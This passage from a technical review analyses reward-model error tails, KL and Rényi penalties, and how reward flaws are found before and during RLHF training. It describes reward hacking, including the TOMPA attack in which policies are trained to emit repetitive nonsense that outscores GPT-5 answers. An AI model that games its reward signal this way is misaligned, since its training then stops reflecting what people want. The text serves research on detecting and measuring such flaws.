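With toxicity scores, the choice can even change the sign of the index. Suppose the log-odds have an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$. The same outputs then have these indices:

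| Scale | $\xi$ |
|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | −1 |
| Log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | 0 |
| $1/(1-p)$, the scale in *Best-of-Tails* | 1 |

All three are correct. What matters for KL-penalized training is the scale on which the algorithm receives its reward.

Best-of-n doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so Gui and colleagues propose a statistic that uses only their ranking. It is the average true reward of the top-scoring outputs minus the average over all outputs. For the Tulu reward model on competition mathematics, this was +0.054 for the top 1% of answers when the model was given both question and answer. When the model was given only the answer, the setting where accuracy later fell, it was −0.031. The statistic requires labelled outputs and doesn't show how large the individual errors are.

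### What a study of reward-model error would need

A study of a single reward model could drop the first two checks, which only matter for comparing models. Testing whether one index is above 0 also takes about half as many exceedances as comparing two indices. The one-index test needs roughly 800 exceedances to detect an index of 0.10 and 200 to detect one of 0.20. But the number of outputs with gold rewards limits the sample. Even the 12,600 answers per prompt in the HedgeTune experiments would supply 500 exceedances only if the top 4% counted as the tail.

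The index should be reported with the average and the average of the worst tenth, as Zhou recommends. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows how much spread matters even when all scores are normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average by $a$ and wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation larger by $b$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly $n = e^{a^2/2b^2}$ draws. For $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, this is about 260 draws.

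The researcher should choose the scale and threshold in advance, along with what to do if the fit fails. Zhou's plan had no such fallback, so the final analysis depended on choices made afterwards. Alternatively, the researcher can make those choices on one half of the data and use the other half for the estimate. Gui and colleagues similarly choose a limit for $n$ on one half of a dataset and test it on the other.

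Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a stricter form of pre-registration in which researchers register an experiment and the criteria for eligible models, then run the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards. The same method could work for reward models. Researchers could not adjust the registered analysis to fit a model's results, because the model would not exist yet.

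The checks also need a test on real outputs where a difference is known to exist, since Zhou has shown them accepting a difference only in simulated data. The 2024 experiment that added a heavy-tailed error based on the word "the" is a suitable case. If the checks rejected an error tail that researchers had deliberately made heavy, a rejection on an ordinary reward model would be little evidence that its error tail is not heavy.

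## Reward distributions after training against the reward model

Most of the tail measurements so far used outputs from models that had not been trained against the reward model being measured. Two groups have since looked at scores after such training. In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a method they call TOMPA to train policies that produce nonsense with very high scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues first experimented with an artificially heavy-tailed reward because, they remark, common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then used an attack similar to TOMPA to compare penalties.

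### A training reward made heavy-tailed

In the first experiment, the policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the team had fine-tuned on ordinary chat data. The proxy was a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the gold reward came from a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters that was not used in training. To make the tail heavier, the team raised the proxy scores to the power 6, 8 or 10, keeping their signs. It also trained with unchanged scores.

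Training used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, here four. Runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, with a check on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ was always 1.

Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy. When the proxy scores were raised to the sixth power or higher, the gold reward rose at first and then collapsed. With unchanged scores, the proxy and gold rewards did not clearly diverge. All four versions of the proxy rank outputs identically, so the collapse seems to come from how the size of the reward affects training.

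This looks more like ordinary overoptimization than catastrophic Goodhart. As the divergence grew, the gold reward moved a long way, first up and then down, whereas catastrophic Goodhart would have left it near the base average.

The team then replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10. The gold reward now typically rose and levelled off, and it kept increasing with the proxy reward over the range the runs covered.

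### Why Rényi penalties punish rare large changes

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln \sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

and it approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a rare output adds little. Take the earlier policy that raises the chance of an extreme output from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The ratio is a million, but its logarithm is only 13.8, and the policy produces such outputs once in a thousand times, so the KL divergence is about 0.013 nats. At order 2, the formula averages the ratio itself and takes the logarithm afterwards. A million times one thousandth is 1,000, which gives about 6.9 nats. At order 10, the same change costs about 13 nats.

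Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that fixing the Rényi divergence limits the gain in average reward for every tail with a given $\theta$, including heavy tails. A similar limit holds for some power laws. If the base policy's rewards have a finite standard deviation $\sigma$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2} - 1}$, where $D_2$ is the order-2 Rényi divergence. For the tail $x^{-3}$, a gain of 150 requires at least 10.3 nats of order-2 divergence, compared with about 0.003 nats of KL divergence.

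The experiments, however, subtracted $\beta$ times the divergence from the reward instead of fixing the divergence, and no order of Rényi penalty can then limit an unbounded heavy-tailed reward. Suppose the reward is the eighth power of a standard normal score. A policy that produces only outputs with scores above 4, in the base policy's proportions, has a divergence of 10.4 nats at every order and a reward above 65,536. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty reduces that reward by only 10.4.

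### Other explanations for the steadier gold reward

GRPO may explain why the penalties had any effect. In its standard form, which Zhang, Huo and colleagues also set out, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the answers to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. Four answers with scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2 show what this does to the eighth power:

| Original score | After the eighth power | Original score, standardized | Eighth power, standardized |
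|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.16 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 256 | 1.16 | 1.50 |

With four answers per group, no standardized reward can exceed 1.5, however extreme the raw reward is. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that occasional extreme rewards dominate the updates, but standardization would largely prevent that. Raising the reward to a power makes it closer to winner-takes-all within each group. If the team used standard GRPO, the experiment may have tested the effect of that change more than the effect of a heavy tail.

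The comparison between penalties also confounds the order of the divergence with the strength of the penalty. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so with $\beta$ fixed at 1 the higher orders are also stronger penalties. Some of the steadiness may therefore reflect weaker optimization. A KL run with a larger $\beta$ would be a better comparison if both runs reached the proxy rewards at which the gold reward had collapsed.

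Large probability ratios on rare outputs are also hard to measure. To save computation, the team estimated the Rényi divergence on only 16 prompts at each check. In the example above, a sample of 16 outputs would miss the rare ones 98% of the time, and the estimated order-2 divergence would then be close to 0 instead of 6.9.

As a robustness check, Zhang, Li and colleagues added heavy-tailed random noise to the proxy reward instead of transforming it. The gold reward again rose and levelled off. But the curves for this check cover only Rényi orders from 2 to 10, with no KL run for comparison. The noise also averages zero for every output, so if training drew new noise each time it scored an output, the policy had no consistent error to exploit.

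### High scores for nonsense

The target in the TOMPA study and in the second experiment was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a highly rated open reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives it 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and an average of 85.8 over seven benchmarks. Zhang, Huo and colleagues also attacked a related model based on Qwen3. They trained policies in two settings and scored eight outputs for each of 100 prompts. The average scores were:

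| Outputs | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Trained policy, first setting | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Trained policy, second setting | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The high-scoring outputs were repetitive fragments of code, punctuation and several languages. In the second setting with the Llama-based model, all 800 outputs scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The average score in that setting was −18.15 before training, so nonsense does not score well by default, and training was needed to produce the kind that does.

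In the first setting, the nonsense scored an average of 16.2 points higher than the GPT-5 answers. Under the logistic formula for preferences, people should choose the nonsense with odds of about ten million to one. They would almost always choose the answer, so the reward model's error on the nonsense must exceed its error on the answers by more than 16 points. The 2024 search on Starling reached only 1.9 points above that model's average for ordinary text. The reward models and search methods differ, but the gap between the two results shows that one unsuccessful search does little to rule out large errors.

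High scores also depended on long outputs. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut the first setting's outputs from 2,048 to 1,792 tokens, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. A sample of short texts might never reveal this kind of flaw.

Yet the fully trained policy's scores show no sign of a long upper tail. In the first setting, the lowest of the eight scores for a prompt averaged 32.16 and the highest 35.01. Eight draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 would have about the same range. The highest score was also no further from the average than the lowest was. Eight outputs per prompt are too few to show rare extremes, but most outputs had very similar scores.

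### Upper-tail growth under different penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B, against the same Llama-based reward model, using 5,000 prompts and outputs of at most 512 tokens. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. A second reward model, from OpenAssistant, scored the outputs during training but did not influence the training.

Under the KL penalty, the target reward kept rising, while the external score rose and then fell. Under both Rényi penalties, the two tended to rise together and then level off. The upper tail of the reward distribution was heaviest with the KL penalty, lighter with the order-2 Rényi penalty, and lightest with the order-4 penalty.

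The team judged the tail by the moment-generating function, $M(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{tU}]$, which gives more weight to high scores as $t$ grows. For a heavy upper tail, this function is infinite at every positive $t$. The average of $e^{tU}$ over a finite sample is always finite, so the team compared its growth as $t$ increases with that of a standard normal distribution, for which $M(t) = e^{t^2/2}$.

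A moment generating function $M(t)$ that grows faster than the standard normal's does not establish a heavy tail. An exponential distribution is light-tailed, but when shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, it has $M(0.8) = 2.25$, compared with 1.38 for the normal. Unstandardized scores can also make $M(t)$ grow faster. If scores are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2, $M(2)$ is about 2,981, compared with 7.4 after standardizing.

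At larger values of $t$, the estimate depends on a few of the highest scores. For standard normal scores, $M(4)$ is 2,981, but most of that comes from scores near 4 or above, which occur about once in 30,000 draws. A sample of 1,000 would usually give a much lower value. Outliers push the estimate too high. A generalized Pareto fit with a standard error would have been easier to interpret.

The first experiment shows that the function can mislead. For the KL run, Zhang, Li and colleagues report that taking the eighth power of the scores raised the function's sample value from 1.80 to 5,770,000 at $t = -0.4$. A negative $t$ gives the most weight to low scores, so these figures describe the lower tail, which optimization avoids. They also depend on where the scores lie. The reported value and growth rate imply that the original scores clustered tightly around −1.47. A constant has no tail,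 but if every score had been exactly −1.47, the eighth power would have turned it into −21.8 and raised the function from 1.80 to about 6,100.

### Two reward models scoring nonsense

The split between target reward and external score is evidence that the target reward had stopped tracking the OpenAssistant model's scores, but it is weaker evidence about answer quality. In this kind of attack, the reward model scores nonsense from the first training step, so there were no good answers for training to make worse. Better answers also cannot explain the initial rise in the external score. The OpenAssistant model probably gives high scores to some kinds of nonsense too.

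The same doubt applies to the Rényi runs, where the target and gold rewards rose together. Zhang, Li and colleagues interpret this as a more stable relationship between the two. But if the outputs were still nonsense, both reward models were increasingly overrating them, and the joint rise is no reason to trust either model.

Nonsense has the same advantage for measuring the error as the random tokens in the 2024 study, because almost all the spread in its scores is error. The second experiment therefore comes closer to measuring the tail of $X$ than most studies of real answers do, but it uses strings that an ordinary chat model would almost never write.

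### Light-tailed before training, heavier-tailed after it

A reward model does not change while a policy trains against it. So if its scores look light-tailed before training and heavier-tailed afterwards, the outputs have changed, and both measurements may be correct.

Exact optimization on a single prompt cannot turn a light tail into a heavy one. Let $M_0$ be the moment-generating function of the base policy's scores. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective weights each output by $e^{U/\beta}$, so its own moment-generating function is

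$$M(t) = \frac{M_0(t + 1/\beta)}{M_0(1/\beta)}.$$

If the base tail is lighter than exponential, $M_0$ is finite everywhere, and so is $M$. For example, normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 stay normal with the same standard deviation after training, and their mean moves to $1/\beta$.

A tail can still look much heavier after training if the base policy has a small group of high-scoring outputs that no sample would contain. Suppose that its scores are standard normal, except that one output in a trillion belongs to a group whose scores are also normal but average 30. A sample of 30,000 would look perfectly normal. The exact solution then depends strongly on the penalty:

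| $\beta$ | Share of outputs from the high-scoring group |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0003% |
| 1.5 | 0.05% |
| 1.3 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 41% |
| 1 | 91% |

At $\beta = 1.3$, a few scores are far above the rest. After standardization, the scores' moment-generating function at $t = 1$ is about 116, compared with 1.65 for a normal distribution. Yet the outputs fall into two groups, the scores within each group are normally distributed, and hardly any output scores above 35. At a slightly lower $\beta$, nearly all outputs belong to the high-scoring group and the long upper tail is gone.

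Real training may pass through similar stages as the policy discovers a flaw, perhaps on some prompts before others. This would reconcile the heavier tail that Zhang, Li and colleagues found with the narrow range of scores in the TOMPA study. The measured tail would also depend on when in training the researcher measures it.

A heavier tail after training is therefore a sign that the reward model makes large errors on outputs that the training run can reach. It does not show that the base policy's scores were heavy-tailed, as the theorem of Kwa and colleagues requires. A researcher who wanted to estimate the base tail from a trained policy's outputs would have to weight each output by its probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the trained one. Neither group reports these weights, and a few large weights could dominate the estimate for outputs this improbable.

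## Why the tail that optimization reaches is hard to sample in advance

Developers who want to find a reward model's large errors before training can sample only the base policy, and $m$ outputs give little information about events rarer than one in $m$. If a flaw affects a fraction $p$ of outputs, a sample of $m$ outputs misses it with probability $(1-p)^m$, or about $e^{-mp}$, which is about 5% when $p = 3/m$. So a flaw that doesn't appear in 30,000 outputs could plausibly still affect as many as one in 10,000.

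The highest-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found in their search on Starling had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama, or about one in $10^{582}$, which is far too rare to find by sampling. The more worrying flaws are common enough for an optimizer to find but too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size.

### A flaw in one output in a million

Suppose the base policy's errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one output in a million contains a phrase that triggers an error of 20. We ignore $V$ here, so a higher error means a higher score.

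| Outputs sampled | Chance of including the flaw | Typical largest ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 30,000 | 3% | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 4.9 |
| 5,000,000 | 99% | 5.2 |

A sample of 30,000 outputs misses the flaw 97% of the time, and the errors then look normal on any quantile plot. In the other 3% of cases, the plot usually has one stray point, like the outlier that made Starling's scores for random tokens hard to interpret. But best-of-n with $n$ = 1,000,000 selects a flawed output 63% of the time, and a policy that always produces one has a KL divergence of only $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats from the base policy.

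A normal curve fitted to the sample would put the chance of an error of 20 below one in $10^{88}$. Under the earlier bound for normal rewards, raising the average error to 20 would then take at least 200 nats, about 14 times the true figure.

A larger sample of ordinary outputs would describe the normal part more precisely but would not correct the forecast, because the errors of 20 come from a different mechanism. Similarly, river records can give a reasonable estimate of a once-in-a-century flood, but they contain no information about what happens if a dam fails.

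The theorem behind peaks over threshold doesn't help either, because the ordinary errors contain no information about errors beyond the one-in-a-million level. The mixture is also light-tailed by definition, because errors above 20 occur only with the tiny probability given by the normal curve, so a researcher could correctly classify the tail as light and still not know about the flaw.

### How many outputs it takes to predict a shifted policy

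There is a general result about this kind of prediction. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from a sample of another, by weighting each observation by the ratio of its two probabilities. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a sample of roughly $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is both necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average. Applied to policies from earlier sections, the rule gives these sample sizes:

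| Policy to predict | KL divergence in nats | Base-policy outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | about 370 |
| Best-of-60,000, the largest $n$ that Gao and colleagues used | 10 | about 22,000 |
| Always produces the one-in-a-million flaw | 13.8 | about 1,000,000 |
| The most heavily optimized Reddit summarizer | 250 | more than $10^{108}$ |

The proviso matters for heavy tails. With the power law $x^{-3}$, raising the frequency of one-in-a-billion errors to one in a thousand took only 0.013 nats, so by the rule, a single output would be enough to predict the result. Chatterjee and Diaconis's separate theorem for rare events uses the divergence of the outputs within the event. Here that divergence is $\ln 10^9 \approx 20.7$ nats, so the required sample is about a billion. The base policy's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the new policy even when the KL divergence is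 small.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using a sample's variance to check whether the sample was large enough. Suppose that a policy produces the one-in-a-million flaw half the time and otherwise matches the base policy. A sample of 30,000 base outputs will probably contain only ordinary ones, each with a weight of 0.5. The estimated average error is about 0, with a standard error of 0.003, although the true average is 10. The weights average 0.5 when they should average 1, but this is the only warning sign, and researchers remove it if they rescale the weights to average 1.

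### Forecasts from the highest observations

Extrapolation has worked better than these examples suggest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict harmful behaviour across far more queries than they had tested. For each query they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. In most experiments the behaviour was one specific harmful answer, so they could read its probability directly from the model even when it was too unlikely to appear in samples.

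Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among many queries. They converted each query's probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and assumed that the scores have an exponential-type tail, so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

The main test covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and four models from Anthropic's Claude family. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a normal curve fitted to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have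 missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the forecasts were usually close but sometimes far off, as one would expect if a few extreme queries behaved differently from the rest.

The direction of the errors also matters, because underestimating the risk gives developers false confidence. The tail method underestimated it in 34% of cases, and the normal curve did so in 72%. The gap between them was even wider for forecasts of how many queries would exceed a fixed probability that few or no tested queries had reached. On those forecasts, the average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for the tail method and 3.7 for the normal curve.

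That comparison also applies to reward models. A curve that fits most of the scores well may still predict the highest ones poorly, so a researcher who wants to extrapolate should fit the top of the distribution separately.

The range of the forecasts carries over less well. They reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation. The line on the plot would indeed be only slightly longer, but a new mechanism is more likely to appear the further it extends. If one query in 100,000 contained an unusually effective trick, the ten highest scores among 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no sign of it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

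They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Best-of-n satisfies this because it only draws more outputs from the base policy, so one could reasonably try to forecast the largest error in 100,000 outputs from 1,000 labelled ones. Reinforcement learning violates the assumption because it is meant to change the distribution.

The other obstacle is labels, because measuring a reward model's error on an output requires knowing the output's true reward. Jones and colleagues got very small probabilities with little compute because a language model assigns a probability to every answer, but nothing similar gives the true reward.

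### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed in a different way. It estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, in any wording, to a particular query. Ordinary testing reveals little about this probability. With one answer per query, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but with 10,000 answers per query, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

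Instead of drawing 10,000 answers, one method alters the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. It samples from this unsafe version and uses importance weights to estimate the probability under the original model. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. If the alteration is too weak, harmful answers stay rare. If it is too strong, the unsafe model writes answers that the original would rarely write, which makes the weights erratic.

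The method would transfer naturally to reward errors. A researcher could lightly train a policy against the proxy, label a few thousand of its outputs, and reweight them to match the base policy's distribution. If light training raised the flaw's frequency from one in a million outputs to one in a thousand, those labels would be enough to find it.

But the method finds only what the altered model produces. If the flaw still appeared in only one in a million answers after light training, the researcher would see nothing unusual and be confident in a wrong estimate. The comparison with brute-force sampling can't rule this out for the rarest behaviour. Angell and colleagues left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the smallest rate they could check against was one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are much smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for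 a query to Microsoft's Phi-4.

A harmless-looking rewording of that query raised the estimate to 1.5 in a thousand. Angell and colleagues compared 25 rewordings of each query, none written as an attack, and found many shifts of several orders of magnitude. They also showed that estimates for 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst case among the other 70%, but this is a modest extrapolation, and because the split was random, nearly every original query must have had versions in both groups. If reward errors are as sensitive to wording, a tail measured on one prompt may not apply even to a paraphrase of it.

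The judge's errors limit both this method and any gold reward. As with pass/fail graders, a low error rate is not enough when the event is rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 and one output in a million is harmful, about 99% of its flags are false, and drawing more samples doesn't change that. To measure very rare reward errors, researchers need a gold reward whose own large errors are even rarer.

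### Labels that go out of date

Training adds a problem that better sampling of the base policy can't solve. Labels collected on base-policy outputs remain correct, but the policy produces those outputs less and less often as training continues.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse how quickly the important outputs change in *Chasing the Tail*. They treat proxy scores as uniform between 0 and 1, so a score is a percentile among the base policy's outputs. With $\beta = 0.01$, about 63% of the outputs from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective then fall in the base policy's top 1%, at a KL divergence of only 3.6 nats. If a developer had labelled 1,000 random base outputs, only about ten would be in that top 1%.

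They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that a reward model that ranks the best outputs correctly can misjudge most of the others with little harm. The claim about the high-reward region depends on the kind of error. In one of their cases, the proxy reverses the order of the best outputs. If the reversal affects the best tenth, the paper's formula implies that even unlimited optimization leaves an output better than 90% of the base policy's. An error that gave the highest scores to the worst thousandth of outputs would do much more harm, because the policy would end up producing only those outputs. A sample of 300 labelled outputs would contain none of them, and so miss the error, about 74% of the time.

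Because scores are percentiles, the analysis also leaves out the size of the errors. It explains where errors do the most damage, regardless of their tail shape.

A stronger model can supply more high-quality examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy. They trained one reward model on pairs of the policy's own answers, one on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one on both sets. GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair. They then trained the policy against each reward model and measured its win rate against the post-trained Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge. They also scored it on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts.

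| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, borrowed answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined rubric | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Borrowed answers alone made the result worse. Adding them to the policy's own answers raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, even with twice as many pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that raise win rates with a language-model judge. They note that other teams have trained good reward models on borrowed answers, but with up to 20 million examples. Their own experiment used about 5,000 pairs of each kind, which is closer to what a developer might have in a specialized field.

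Their remedy is a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 writes the rubric, a smaller model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. To refine the rubric, GPT-4.1 compares the two answers that currently score highest and adds criteria that distinguish them. For a question about a girl with an infected blood clot behind the eye, two strong answers each scored 18 out of 20. One recommended urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After GPT-4.1 added this and other points to the rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

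The best refined rubric used four pairs of strong answers from 16 models. It gave the highest win rate and HealthBench score in the table, and in longer runs it delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which inflates the win rate if its rubrics and judgments share mistakes, so the HealthBench improvement is stronger evidence.

Even after refinement, the rubrics were weak on high-quality answers. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the best refined rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the initial one. On pairs from the base policy, agreement rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A tie counted as a disagreement, so chance would be below 50%. Qwen3-8B's answers are better than the base policy's, but they are not the extreme outputs that hard optimization finds, so the study does not test the rubrics' accuracy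 on those outputs.

### Measuring again during training

*SimHack* (2026) argues that counting how often the initial policy already exploits each flaw is not enough to predict which flaws training will exploit, because a policy that rarely exploits a flaw may discover it during training and then exploit it much more often. The outcome also depends on several parts of the training recipe and can differ between runs of the same recipe.

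*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines how often a language-model judge accepts a given meaningless answer with how often the policy produces it, both measured before training. To have such answers to measure, the researchers taught the policy 14 kinds, each making up between 0.3% and 4% of its fine-tuning examples. They then drew 4,000 outputs from each set of problems. They add half an occurrence to each count, so an answer that never appears gets an estimated rate of about one in 8,000, whether its true rate is one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

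The alternative is to label fresh outputs at intervals during training. This can be far more efficient than sampling the base policy, because training itself makes the flaw more common. With 1,000 labelled outputs at each check, the chance of seeing the flaw from the earlier example would rise as follows:

| Outputs with the flaw | Chance that 1,000 outputs include one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
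| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |

The checks have to be frequent because an exploited flaw can spread quickly. In the exact solution for that example, lowering $\beta$ from 2.9 to 1.4 raises the flaw's share from 0.1% to 55%. A developer who checked only at those two points would have a fair chance of missing the flaw at the first and would find it in most outputs at the second. Each check also covers only the current policy, so it cannot rule out exploitation later in training.

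Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that repeatedly collecting human feedback, as Bai and colleagues did, is costly and slow. If measuring the size of each error takes 100 comparisons per output, twenty checks of 1,000 outputs would take two million comparisons. If people only flag outputs that the reward model has badly overrated, one judgement per output may be enough, which would reduce the total to 20,000 judgements.
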